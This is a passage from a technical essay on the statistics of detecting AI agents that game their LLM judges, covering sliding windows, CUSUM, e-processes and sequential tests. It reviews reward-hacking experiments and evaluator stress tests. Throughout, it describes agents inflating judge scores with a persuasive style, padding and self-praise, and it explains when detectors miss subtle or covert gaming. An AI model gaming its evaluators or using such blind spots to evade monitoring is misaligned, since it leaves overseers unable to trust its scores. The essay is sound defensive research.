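*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) found the same bias in simulations based on image classifiers, and it was worst for perfectly calibrated models. The paper also tested how often calibration error reveals real miscalibration at a 5% false-alarm rate. With fewer than 500 samples, miscalibration had to exceed 10% to be detected reliably, and detecting 2% miscalibration took more than 10,000 samples. Putting equal numbers of answers in each bin reduced the bias, as did estimators that subtract the error expected by chance. These figures depend on the simulated confidence scores, but they don't support a minimum of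 50 samples.

### Fifty evaluations from ten tasks

So far, we have assumed that each answer is independent of the others. This assumption fails in an optimisation loop, which scores several attempts at the same task. If a clause is unusually hard, the agent will probably fail on most of its redesigns too.

Statisticians measure this with the *intraclass correlation* ρ, the correlation between results from the same group. As with correlated judges, when there are m attempts per task, the variance of the average is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, called the *design effect*. Suppose 50 evaluations come from ten clauses with five attempts at each, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 50 evaluations provide about as much information as 17 independent ones. The standard error rises from 0.057 to 0.098, and the false-alarm rate for perfectly calibrated judges rises from 0.8% to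 about 13%. Detecting a gap of 0.15 would take 168 evaluations instead of 56.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for repeated attempts. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports results from agents run up to 64 times on each question. The correlation was between 0.30 and 0.77 on GAIA, a set of tasks that require reasoning and tools, and between 0.50 and 0.71 on FRAMES, which requires combining information from several documents. Over the GAIA range, 50 evaluations from ten tasks would be worth between 12 and 23 independent ones. Those runs repeated an unchanged agent, whereas Forge alters the team between attempts, which may lower the correlation.

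For a fixed number of runs, more tasks are better than more attempts per task. In an example by Mustahsan and colleagues, 400 runs spread over 100 tasks gave a standard error 68% lower than 400 runs on ten tasks. However, one of their formulas for the standard error divides by the total number of runs, as if every run were independent. With 64 runs per question and a correlation of 0.5, this would make the standard error almost six times too small.

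If no more tasks are available, extra attempts at the existing ones still help. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a 2024 example by Miller in which more responses per question cut the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%.

Different tasks from the same source, such as clauses from one contract, can also depend on one another. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this on maths problems generated from templates. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, but 9.2 points when they came from ten. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals did not account for the difference, and with ten templates they contained the true score only about half the time.

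The correlation was about 0.74 between maths problems from the same template but only 0.037 between programming tasks from the same software project. If 50 clauses come from five contracts, ten from each, they could give as much information as about 7 independent clauses at the first value or 38 at the second. Nobody has published the correlation for contract review, so an operator would have to estimate it from past labelled work.

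Qiu's results suggest that this is feasible. Widening the intervals using a correlation estimated from other data brought their coverage back to 93–98% for ordinary accuracy scores. Estimating the correlation from the evaluated sample worked badly when there were few sources. With tasks from only two projects, the intervals covered the true score 53% of the time, because there is little information in two projects about how much projects differ.

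### Extra judges do not multiply the sample

A panel of three judges produces 150 verdicts on 50 answers but only 50 observations of the agent's accuracy, because each answer is either right or wrong however many judges read it. The standard error of the accuracy therefore remains 0.057.

Extra verdicts do help to measure approval rates and pooled entropy, but less than their number suggests. Suppose each of the three judges is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are completely independent. They still read the same answers, so their verdicts agree more often than chance. Each approves 74% of answers, and two judges both approve 65%, which gives a correlation of

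(0.65 − 0.74²) / (0.74 × 0.26) = 0.53.

By the same design-effect formula, the 150 verdicts carry about as much information as 73 independent ones. Real judges also share mistakes, as those in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* did, so the effective number is closer to 50.

Formulas for effective votes are also approximate when a panel mixes strong and weak judges. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the usual formula gives the exact reduction in the variance of the average error only when every judge's errors have the same variance.

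### Four signals, checked repeatedly

The calibration signal's false-alarm rate of 0.8% is for a single check. Over 1,000 evaluations, a detector that checks 20 separate windows of 50 has a 15% chance of at least one false alarm from this signal.

If the detector instead drops the oldest answer and recalculates after every evaluation, it makes 951 checks. Neighbouring windows share 49 of their 50 answers, so false alarms come in clusters. I estimate roughly that the calibration signal produces about 0.7 clusters per 1,000 evaluations, so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.7), or about 50%.

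Bhardwaj's detector also checks four signals. If each had a 1% false-alarm rate and they were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 4% per window and 55% over 20 windows. The signals share outputs and judges, so the real figures would probably be lower, but the published design isn't detailed enough to calculate them. Requiring two signals to agree would reduce false alarms but miss more gaming.

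The simplest safeguard is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of checks. To keep the total at 5% over 80 checks, each check is allowed only 0.0625%. Detecting a gap of 0.15 with 80% power then takes about 130 labelled answers per window instead of 56. Arawjo considers this correction too conservative when comparisons share the same items and therefore depend strongly on one another, as these signals do. The number of answers needed is probably somewhere between 56 and 130.

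### Where the normal approximation fails

The calculations for the calibration gap mostly rely on the *central limit theorem*, which states that the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against using it for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. They simulated 80,000 evaluations of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, with true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1, and checked how often each method's interval contained the true value. Even with 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the theorem contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by resampling the data, also did poorly.

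The failure is most obvious when an agent gets all ten answers right. The estimated standard error is then zero and the normal interval shrinks to a single point, even though ten answers can't prove the agent perfect. For the same answers, the *Wilson interval*, which is designed for proportions, runs from 0.72 to 1.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian method. The Bayesian method starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After s correct answers out of n, the accuracy has a beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + n − s, and the middle 95% of that distribution is the interval. The exact Clopper–Pearson method guarantees its coverage, but its intervals are usually wider than necessary.

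For the contract agent, the choice of method matters less than the size of the window. With 40 of 50 answers correct, the normal interval for accuracy is 0.69 to 0.91, the Wilson interval is 0.67 to 0.89 and the Clopper-Pearson interval is 0.66 to 0.90. If the judges' confidence is 0.90, the Wilson interval for the true gap is 0.01 to 0.23. The normal approximation also estimates power fairly well, giving 19%, 50% and 81% for gaps of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, compared with 19%, 42% and 81% from exact counts. It is good enough for planning a window of 50 at this accuracy, but not for interpreting ten answers or an agent that is almost always right.

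The Bayesian method can also give a probability instead of a yes-or-no warning. If 40 of 50 answers are correct and the judges' confidence is 0.96, the measured gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.16. Bhardwaj's detector then issues a warning, although the probability that the true gap exceeds 0.15 is only about 63%.

None of the simple alternatives solves the problem of dependent evaluations. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated questions in groups, only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every sample size. Their method for comparing two models on the same questions would suit a comparison of the contract agent's old and new prompts, but Arawjo found that it deteriorates beyond about 125 questions. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a sample size above which the normal approximation is always safe, because it depends on the data.

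## Why infrequent use delays detection, and what sequential tests recover

An agent that reviews 50 clauses an hour fills a window of 50 evaluations in an hour. At one clause a day, the window takes 50 days to fill, and at one a week it takes almost a year. If lawyers label only one in five answers, collecting 50 labels for the calibration signal takes 250 evaluations, or nearly five years at one clause a week.

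These times run from the start of a new deployment until its first window is full. The delay in detecting gaming is separate and starts when the gaming begins, which may be long after the window has filled.

If a detector needs 30 gamed evaluations before it raises an alarm, about 30 gamed answers reach users, whether that takes an hour or seven months. A rarely used system therefore does not necessarily let more gamed work through, but in the slower case people would rely on the agent for seven months before anyone investigated. By then the agent, the judges and the contracts might all have changed.

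### Old results dilute new ones

Suppose the window holds 50 labelled answers with a calibration gap of zero when gaming begins. Each new answer pushes out an old one, so after *k* gamed answers the average gap is

*g* × *k*/50,

where *g* is the gap among the gamed answers. If *g* is 0.30, the average reaches Bhardwaj's limit of 0.15 only after 25 gamed answers. If *g* is 0.20, it takes 38. A gap of 0.15 reaches the limit only when all 50 answers are new, and a smaller one can trigger a warning only by chance.

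The contract agent's gap starts at 0.10, and the persuasive style raises it to 0.16. The average then passes 0.15 after 42 answers, which takes more than eight weeks at five clauses a week. A shorter window would discard the honest results sooner but cause more false alarms.

### What can go wrong while the window fills

A detector that looks for change needs a reference period, and the agent may already be gaming the judges during it. At one clause a week, a reference period of 50 evaluations lasts almost a year. If the optimisation loop adopts the persuasive style halfway through, the reference gap is 0.13 instead of 0.10, so a later gap of 0.16 looks like a rise of 0.03 instead of 0.06. Detecting the smaller rise takes about four times as many labels. If the agent used the style from the start, there is no change to detect. An operator can avoid both problems by running the original prompt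 on stored contracts and building the reference from those results before switching the optimiser on.

The judges, the models and the tasks may also change before the window is full. If the provider replaces the judge model every six months, a system with one evaluation a week collects about 26 evaluations from each version, so a window of 50 always includes more than one version. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists users, tools and retrieved documents as other things that can change. When a monitor detects a change, according to the paper, operators may need to suspend the old calibration guarantees and rebuild them. If the system is rarely used, they might not finish before the next change.

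Gaming may also affect only a few outputs. If a lawyer fully checks 50 answers and finds no gaming, the true rate could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence, because 0.942⁵⁰ is about 0.05. If 2% of answers are gamed, a sample of 50 will contain none of them 36% of the time. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes 299 checked answers with no gaming, or almost six years at one a week.

Gaming this rare barely changes an average. If 5% of answers go from right to wrong while the judges stay just as confident, the calibration gap grows by 0.05, and detecting that takes about 500 labels. A canary case, which is a test that no honest agent can pass, avoids this problem because a single pass is evidence of cheating.

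### The optimiser also has less to learn from

Infrequent use should slow down gaming as well as detection if the optimiser learns only from live work, because the optimiser also needs evaluations. If it scores ten answers for each prompt it tries, it can try five prompts an hour on a system with 50 evaluations an hour, but only about five a year on a system with one evaluation a week. With so few scores, it will often pick a prompt that scored well by luck.

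This protection disappears if someone tuned the agent elsewhere. A developer might test thousands of prompts overnight on stored contracts, with the same judges, and then install the agent with the highest-scoring prompt in an office that reviews one clause a week. Gaming would then be present from the first live evaluation. Users of Qualixar OS could easily be in this position, because they may not know how the original developers tuned their agents. Bhardwaj describes a marketplace with templates for 47 agents, and the platform can import agents from four other formats.

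### Adding up evidence one answer at a time

Sequential tests evaluate the evidence after every observation instead of waiting for a fixed number of observations. The classic method for detecting a change is the CUSUM (cumulative sum), which E. S. Page published in 1954.

Suppose the judges normally agree with the lawyers' labels on 80% of answers, and the operator wants to know if agreement falls to 50%. The *likelihood ratio* compares how probable each new result is under the two rates:

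- If judges and lawyer agree, the ratio is 0.50/0.80 = 0.625, and its logarithm is −0.47.
- If they disagree, the ratio is 0.50/0.20 = 2.5, and its logarithm is +0.92.

The CUSUM statistic S starts at zero. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) gives the rule for updating it:

S_new = max(0, S_old + ln(likelihood ratio)).

One disagreement raises S from 0 to 0.92. An agreement then lowers it to 0.45, and another returns it to 0, because S can't become negative. A long honest history therefore can't offset new evidence, whereas earlier honest results in a sliding window dilute it.

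The detector warns when S reaches an alarm level *h*. According to *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019), false alarms are then at least e^*h* evaluations apart on average. Setting *h* to ln 1,000, or about 6.91, guarantees an average of at least 1,000 evaluations between false alarms. At that level, the detector cannot warn until it has recorded eight disagreements.

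### The limit on detection delay

Gary Lorden worked out in 1971 how fast such a detector can be. No single method is fastest for every possible starting time of the change, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, explains. Lorden therefore looked for the method with the shortest average delay in the worst case. If the average run between false alarms must be at least γ evaluations, that delay is roughly

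ln γ / D,

where D is the information per evaluation. This is the average log-likelihood ratio after the change, also called the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) gives the intuition: a detector has to collect ln γ nats of evidence before it can warn, and each observation supplies D nats on average.

If agreement falls from 0.80 to 0.50, then

D = 0.5 × ln 0.625 + 0.5 × ln 2.5 = 0.223 nats.

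If we accept one false alarm per 1,000 evaluations, the delay is 6.91/0.223, or about 31 labelled answers. If agreement falls only to 0.65, D is 0.061 and the delay is about 113 labelled answers. Halving the fall makes the delay almost four times as long.

A yes-or-no label contains little information. The hallucination study used 33 measurements for each token (a short piece of text) and estimated that they supplied 3.5 nats of information, about 16 times as much as one label in the first example.

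Lorden's formula becomes exact only as false alarms become extremely rare, and here it overstates the delay. A simplified CUSUM shows by how much. The operator starts a running total at zero, adds 2 for each disagreement, subtracts 1 for each agreement, never lets the total fall below zero, and investigates when it reaches 11. The table below gives the exact average number of labelled answers before a warning. Its last column uses a threshold of 6 instead.

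| Agreement with trusted labels | Warning at 11 | Warning at 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (no change) | 1,051 | 91 |
| 0.75 | 283 | 48 |
| 0.65 | 58 | 20 |
| 0.50 | 20 | 10 |

The tally takes 20 answers instead of 31 to detect the larger fall, and 58 instead of 113 to detect the smaller one, with about the same rate of false alarms.

When gaming is blatant, the tally is only slightly faster than a window that is already full. With a gap of 0.30, the window's average reaches the limit after 25 gamed answers, and the tally needs about five fewer. The tally helps more in a new deployment, because it can trigger a warning long before the deployment has 50 labels.

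Sparse deployments can also use a lower alarm level, because their false alarms are less frequent. A tally that warns at 6 gives a false alarm every 91 labelled answers on average. That would be about 13 a day on a system with 50 labelled answers an hour, but one every 21 months on a system with one labelled answer a week. On the slower system, the lower alarm level lets the operator learn of the fall to 0.50 after about ten weeks instead of 20.

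### Choosing what to count

The choice of signal can matter more than the alarm level. The original contract panel agrees with the lawyers on 92% of answers before the change in style and 85% after it. By Lorden's formula, with γ at 1,000, detecting that fall takes about 256 labelled answers. But gaming mainly makes the panel approve wrong answers, and such approvals rise from 4% to 15% of all answers. A CUSUM that counts only wrong approvals detects the change after about 73 labelled answers. At five labels a week, this cuts the delay from almost a year to about 15 weeks.

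A CUSUM also works best for changes about as large as the one it was designed for. The simplified tally tends to rise only if judges and lawyers disagree on more than a third of answers. If agreement falls only to 0.75, a warning requires a chance run of disagreements and takes 283 answers on average. According to *Many Steps into One* (2026), most analyses of poorly matched CUSUMs assume that the statistic still tends to rise after the change. An operator who expects subtle gaming should set the CUSUM for a small change, though it will then respond more slowly to a large one.

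Sequential methods can't detect gaming that doesn't change the distribution of the data. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) is about an adversary who wants to keep a change hidden. In that setting, D is zero only when the data have the same distribution before and after the change. As D approaches zero, the detection delay grows without limit.

### AgentAssay's sequential tests

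An operator who has just changed a prompt needs to know whether the new version is good enough to deploy. Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test* suits this question because it ends in a decision, whereas a CUSUM keeps monitoring. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adapts the test to agents. The agent runs a task repeatedly, an evaluator marks each run pass or fail, and the test stops once the evidence is strong enough either way.

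Suppose the agent should pass 90% of runs, and the operator wants to catch a fall to 80%. The operator tolerates a 5% chance of rejecting a good version and a 10% chance of accepting a bad one. Each failed run adds 0.69 to the log-likelihood ratio, and each passed run subtracts 0.12. The operator rejects the version if the total reaches 2.89 and accepts it if the total falls to −2.25.

By Bhardwaj's formulas, this sequential test takes about 54 runs on average, whether the true pass rate is 0.90 or 0.80. His worked example gives 34 runs for the weaker agent, but that does not follow from the formula. A fixed-length test with the same error rates needs about 100 runs, so stopping early cuts the number of runs roughly in half.

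His experiments produced a larger saving of 78%, with 22 runs instead of 100. But the agents in that comparison passed every run, and the test stopped after 22 runs each time. Agents that sometimes fail would usually need more runs.

The experiments also could not show whether the test catches a decline, because no agent's pass rate declined. Bhardwaj lists the power of both the fixed and the sequential test as 0.00 for this reason. He reports a power of 0.86 in one place and 0.79 in another for a different method, which compares "behavioral fingerprints" of 14 measurements such as tool use, number of steps and output length. Since he had not introduced a known fault, we cannot tell how many of these detections were false alarms. He writes that he is preparing experiments with deliberately introduced regressions.

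A fingerprint might reveal padding because it makes answers longer, but so does thoroughness. The pass-or-fail test depends entirely on who decides what passes. Bhardwaj warns that a language-model judge mixes its own errors with the agent's, and recommends deterministic checks where possible. If the agent has learned to fool the judges that decide what passes, a sequential test will approve the gamed version sooner.

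### An explicit verdict of "inconclusive"

AgentAssay calculates a 95% Wilson interval for an agent version's pass rate and compares it with the required rate. The version passes if the whole interval is at or above that rate, fails if the whole interval is below it, and otherwise gets an inconclusive verdict. In Bhardwaj's example, the required rate is 85% and the agent passes 90% of its runs. The verdict is inconclusive after 50 and 100 runs, and a pass after 200.

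The gaming detector in Qualixar OS would also benefit from an "inconclusive" result. Its four risk levels do not distinguish "no sign of gaming" from "too little data to tell", and a rarely used deployment may have too little data for years. AgentAssay sends inconclusive results to a person before release, which would be a sensible rule for a gaming detector too.

AgentAssay can also start a test from earlier results. This is useful when runs are scarce, but safe only if those results came from the same version of the agent or one with a similar pass rate. Under Bhardwaj's bound, a head start of 1 nat from unsuitable results could raise a 5% error rate to almost 14%. He leaves continuous monitoring of live agents to future work and names CUSUM as a basis for it.

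### Tests that allow constant checking

When evaluations arrive slowly, people may well check the results after each one, but with ordinary significance tests every check adds to the risk of a false alarm. Li tried the common practice of repeating a significance test at the 5% level on a rolling window after every new observation. It gave false alarms on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

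A test based on an *e-process* remains valid however often anyone checks the results. The e-process is like the money held by a gambler who starts with £1 and bets against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, the bets are at best fair, so the gambler's average holding never exceeds £1, whatever rule the gambler uses to stop. *Ville's inequality* implies that the chance of ever reaching £20 is then at most 1 in 20. To keep the probability of a false alarm to at most α, the detector warns when the e-process reaches 1/α. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) notes that users may also stop because the evidence looks weak, for instance when the e-process falls below 0.1.

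The likelihood ratios from the CUSUM example can form an e-process. The detector multiplies a running total by 0.625 for each agreement and by 2.5 for each disagreement. If agreement is still 0.80, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1, so the total is not expected to grow. If agreement is 0.50 from the first answer, the total reaches 20 after about 13 labelled answers.

But a simple e-process is slow to detect gaming that starts later. After 50 honest answers, its total has typically fallen to about 1/15,000, and it then takes about 57 gamed answers to reach 20. A CUSUM avoids this because its statistic can't go below zero, but it eventually gives a false alarm, whereas the e-process limits the chance of ever giving one over the system's lifetime. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) mentions "e-detectors", which extend e-processes to changes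 that start at an unknown time.

Li's experiments suggest that e-processes can also be more sensitive in practice. He compared one with the Page-Hinkley test, a relative of the CUSUM, on the switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to the more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. On assistant responses, the e-process detected the switch in 97% of runs and Page-Hinkley in 8%. Page-Hinkley also needed 60 unchanged streams to set its alarm level, and a sparse deployment would not have that much data.

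The guarantees still depend on assumptions that gaming can break. *E-valuator* (2025) uses an e-process to decide, step by step, whether an agent's run is heading for failure, but it has to learn from labelled examples what successful and unsuccessful runs look like. Estimating this from data weakens the guarantee, as *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains. If gamed runs were labelled successful, the test would learn to accept them. *CELEUS* (2026) gives valid results while choosing the most informative items to evaluate, but it assumes that the model was fixed before anyone drew the pool of test items, which isn't true of an agent that a loop keeps rewriting.

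### Pooling, replay and re-judging

Sequential tests make efficient use of the evidence a deployment has collected, but they don't add to it. A deployment that is used infrequently may be able to get more evidence from other deployments or from stored work.

If ten offices each review one clause a week with the same prompt and judges, they produce 50 evaluations in five weeks. Each evaluation covers a new answer to a new clause, so it adds evidence about the prompt. The offices need to share only whether the judges agreed with the lawyers, not the text of the contracts.

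Pooling can hide gaming that affects only one office, for example because only its prompt has changed. A gap of 0.20 there raises the average across ten offices by 0.02. An operator can run a separate CUSUM for each office alongside the pooled one. To keep the combined false-alarm rate of the ten separate tests equal to that of a single test, each needs an alarm level higher by ln 10. By Lorden's formula, detecting a fall to 0.50 then takes about ten more labelled answers.

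Replaying stored tasks does more to remove the calendar delay. An operator can get 50 new answers in an afternoon by running the current agent on 50 old clauses. If a lawyer has already decided whether each clause breaks a rule, the operator can use those labels to check the agent's new verdicts, but someone still has to read its new reasons. Operators can also run stress tests on demand.

Bhardwaj estimates that reusing the old version's stored results instead of running it again halves the cost of comparing two versions. His analysis also shows that stored results can reveal past rule violations without new runs, but they contain no evidence about a new version that has never run.

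Replay works only if the old clauses resemble current work and the optimiser has not already used them. New clauses are still more informative than repeated runs of the same clause.

Re-judging old outputs with the same judges adds almost no information about the agent, because it averages out random variation in the verdicts but repeats any bias the judges share. It is still useful for detecting a changed judge. With Li's larger frozen set, detecting the more lenient Gemini model took a median of 498 items on assistant responses, or almost ten years at one item a week. But those items involved only about 100 re-scored answers, and re-scoring doesn't have to wait for live work, so an operator could do it all in a day.

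New labels from a lawyer add information even if the outputs are old. If a lawyer labels 50 answers from the past year, the operator gains 50 trusted labels and may learn when the judges began to overrate the agent.

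## Controlled experiments on detecting gamed scores

Windows and sequential tests can detect gaming only if it changes the signal they track. To find out whether it does, researchers need experiments in which they know the outputs' true quality, or at least measure it better than the judge that supplies the score. Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights and not just its prompt.

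### How far scores and quality diverge

In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured how a proxy score can keep rising while true quality falls. Its proxies were reward models, but newer experiments show the same pattern with language-model judges and rubrics.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to answer medical and science questions. The reward was the weighted share of rubric criteria that a single judge marked as met. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and weak judge, and others used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the same answers against the same rubrics but did not influence training.

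Every 25 training steps, the researchers took 300 test questions per subject and identified the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit. Their *exploitation rate* is the share of these criteria that all three reference judges reject. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. An inconsistent judge will newly credit some criteria by chance, so a rising rate is better evidence of gaming than a high one.

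On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the reference panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%. This nine-point gap was a poor guide to how much the results of training with each judge would differ. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at its last checkpoint.

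The reference panel is also made up of language models, so it may share some of the training judge's errors. But its members agree with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another, and the exploitation rate counts only unanimous rejections, which makes it a conservative estimate.

Using a stronger judge did not make the rubric reliable. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but judges who compared the answers without it preferred the original model's. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A calibration gap would not reveal this kind of gaming if the trusted labels came from experts applying the same rubric.

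Two other studies found the same weakness in other judges. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used small judges built on Qwen3-1.7B for training and GPT-OSS-120B as the reference judge. All the trained models eventually earned very high rewards from their training judges. The reference scores of models trained with judges that don't reason before giving a verdict fell to a very low level. The scores of models trained with reasoning judges also fell, but by less and from a higher peak.

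*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with known answers. It reports that reinforcement learning easily exploited judges that had no worked examples. The exploits were ordinary wrong solutions, so a detector that looks for strange or padded text might have missed them.

When a stronger judge is used as a proxy for true quality, the size of the gap between the two judges' scores is weak evidence of gaming. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) therefore looks only at whether the gap widens during training, which a fixed bias in either judge cannot cause. The method can still understate gaming if the stronger judge also starts to overrate the new outputs.

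### Gaming with a known starting point

To measure detection delay, researchers have to know when gaming began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL that adds a known bias to a judge. The reward is

J_biased = J_clean + 0.5 × b,

where J_clean is an ordinary judge's score and b is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature, such as certain words or self-praise, and 0 if it doesn't. Gaming begins when two measures have both crossed a threshold: the average difference between the biased and clean scores, and the share of high-scoring outputs that contain the feature. The researchers tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the starting point that came up most often.

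Qwen3-4B was trained on two datasets with four biases each, and gaming emerged in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. On the instruction-following dataset, the model began to exploit a preference for certain words at step 116, for a particular format at step 301 and for self-praise at step 478. Some of these starting points are uncertain, and the model could have begun exploiting the format bias at any point between steps 301 and 443.

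Gaming tended to start sooner when the rewarded feature already appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones. Early in training, such a feature becomes more common as the answers improve, which would make the start of gaming hard to distinguish from real progress.

The model can also improve while it games the judge. Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training with the clean judge. Training with a judge that rewarded certain words raised the score only to 44.4, and training with a judge that rewarded self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

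CHERRL can therefore test whether a detector finds a planted bias and how long it takes. The clean score comes from a language model with its own biases, which the trained model may be exploiting at the same time, so CHERRL cannot rule out other gaming.

### Gaming without training

In the essay experiment by Pan and colleagues, the judge's scores ended up above the human ratings without any training. The judge also wrote feedback for the next revision, much as the judges in Qualixar OS do. The human raters used the same criteria as the judge, so different instructions cannot explain the gap.

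It opened within five rounds of revision, and Bhardwaj's platform allows five redesigns per task. Similar gaming could therefore develop fully within one task, long before a window of 50 fills.

### How an evaluator stress test works

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, alter an existing output and have the judge score it again. If the score depends heavily on presentation, the output may have earned it by pleasing the judge. This test can be run on outputs that already exist, whereas a detector that monitors live scores has to wait for them to arrive.

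The test creates ten variants of each output:

- Five keep the meaning but change the layout, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headings. Their length stays within 5% of the original.
- Five keep the layout but change the text, by paraphrasing it or extracting the key information.

The average drop in score across the first five variants is the format sensitivity, Δ_fmt, and the average drop across the other five is the content sensitivity, Δ_cnt. The test then calculates

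G = Δ_fmt / (Δ_fmt + Δ_cnt + ε),

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. It flags the output if G exceeds 0.6, a threshold that the researchers chose using human labels on a separate set of outputs.

Suppose the contract agent writes an answer full of headings and bullet points, and the judges score it 0.90. Plain-prose versions average 0.70, and paraphrases in the original layout average 0.85. The two drops are 0.20 and 0.05, so G is 0.80 and the test flags the answer. If the plain-prose versions averaged 0.86 and the paraphrases 0.80, G would be 0.29 and the answer would pass.

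Each variant must also pass an automatic audit to check that it still means the same as the original. The audit requires a similarity score above 0.85 and uses another model to check that each version implies the other. About 94% of the layout variants and 92% of the text variants pass. False alarms rise from 6.2% to 18.3% when layout variants fail the audit.

Such a test lets an operator generate more evaluations even when the agent is rarely used. One new answer yields 11 scores, and 50 stored answers yield 550. But the extra scores measure how the judge reacts to the same 50 answers, not how accurate the agent is.

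### Problems with the formula

The text variants must preserve the meaning to pass the audit, so the content sensitivity, Δ_cnt, mostly measures how much wording affects the judge's score. It does not measure the quality of the content. An ideal judge would respond only to meaning and give all 11 versions nearly the same score, so G would be a ratio of two small random numbers.

The ratio is also unreliable when the two drops have opposite signs. In one of Akter and colleagues' examples of gaming, Δ_fmt is 0.31 and Δ_cnt is −0.12 because the paraphrases scored higher than the original. This makes G 1.63, outside the paper's stated range of 0 to 1. The test would still flag this output. But if Δ_fmt were 0.10, G would be about −5 and the output would pass, even though only its layout was raising its score.

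The paper offers a theorem that links the test to true quality. If G exceeds the threshold τ, the judge overrates the output on average by at least

τ/(1 − τ) × Δ_cnt − δ,

where δ, at most 0.15, allows for variants that change the meaning slightly. The full version subtracts a further term for mistakes by the audit. With τ at 0.6 and δ at its maximum, the bound is 1.5 × Δ_cnt − 0.15, which is positive only if Δ_cnt is above 0.10. In the example of gaming above, it is −0.33, so the theorem guarantees nothing about an output that the researchers themselves consider gamed.

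The test would probably also miss the contract agent's vocabulary trick. Changing the layout leaves "material breach" in place, but paraphrasing may remove the phrase and lower the score. That drop would count as an effect of content, making the test less likely to flag the answer.

### Precision and recall

Akter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on four tasks: summarisation, following instructions, refusing unsafe requests and writing long answers with citations. They used two training methods and two judges, GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B, giving 32 combinations of model size, task, training method and judge. Three people labelled each of 1,200 response pairs, and 17.1% of the pairs showed gaming.

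The full system combines the stress test with two other detectors. One tracks the correlation between judges' and humans' scores, and the other checks for correct answers reached through invalid reasoning. *Precision* is the share of flagged outputs that are gamed, *recall* is the share of gamed outputs that the system flags, and *F1* combines the two in one number.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
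|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the output alone | 52.1% | 54.8% | 0.534 |
| Disagreement between judges | 67% | 66% | 0.66 |
| Full system without the stress test | 68.1% | 70.8% | 0.694 |
| Full system without correlation tracking | 69.2% | 72.1% | 0.706 |
| Full system | 71.7% | 75.2% | 0.734 |
| Full system with a judge prompted to resist gaming | 78.9% | 79.1% | 0.789 |

The abstract gives higher figures for the method, 74.2% and 78.6%, which are identical to the results for one combination, summaries by the 8-billion-parameter model with GPT-4 as judge. The plain average of the 32 combinations is 72.7% and 76.1%. The differences are small, but 71.7% and 75.2% are safer to quote because the paper's comparisons use them.

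The stress test adds only four points to the F1 score. Much of the rest of the system's performance comes from correlation tracking, which needs human scores for current outputs. The paper's protocol requires human labels only during the first five training checkpoints, so updating the correlation after that would require more labels.

This also casts doubt on the claim that the system warns of a decline a median of three checkpoints before people notice it. In the summarisation runs, the warnings came at checkpoints 3 and 4, which fall inside the calibration period. If the researchers spread the 1,200 labels evenly, each checkpoint in each combination had fewer than four labels, far too few for a reliable correlation.

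Without correlation tracking, the system needs no human scores once its thresholds are set. At 69.2% precision and 72.1% recall, it would catch about 148 of the 205 gamed outputs and wrongly flag 66 of the 995 honest ones, a false-alarm rate of 6.6%. If only 2% of outputs were gamed, more than four in five flags would be false at the same error rates.

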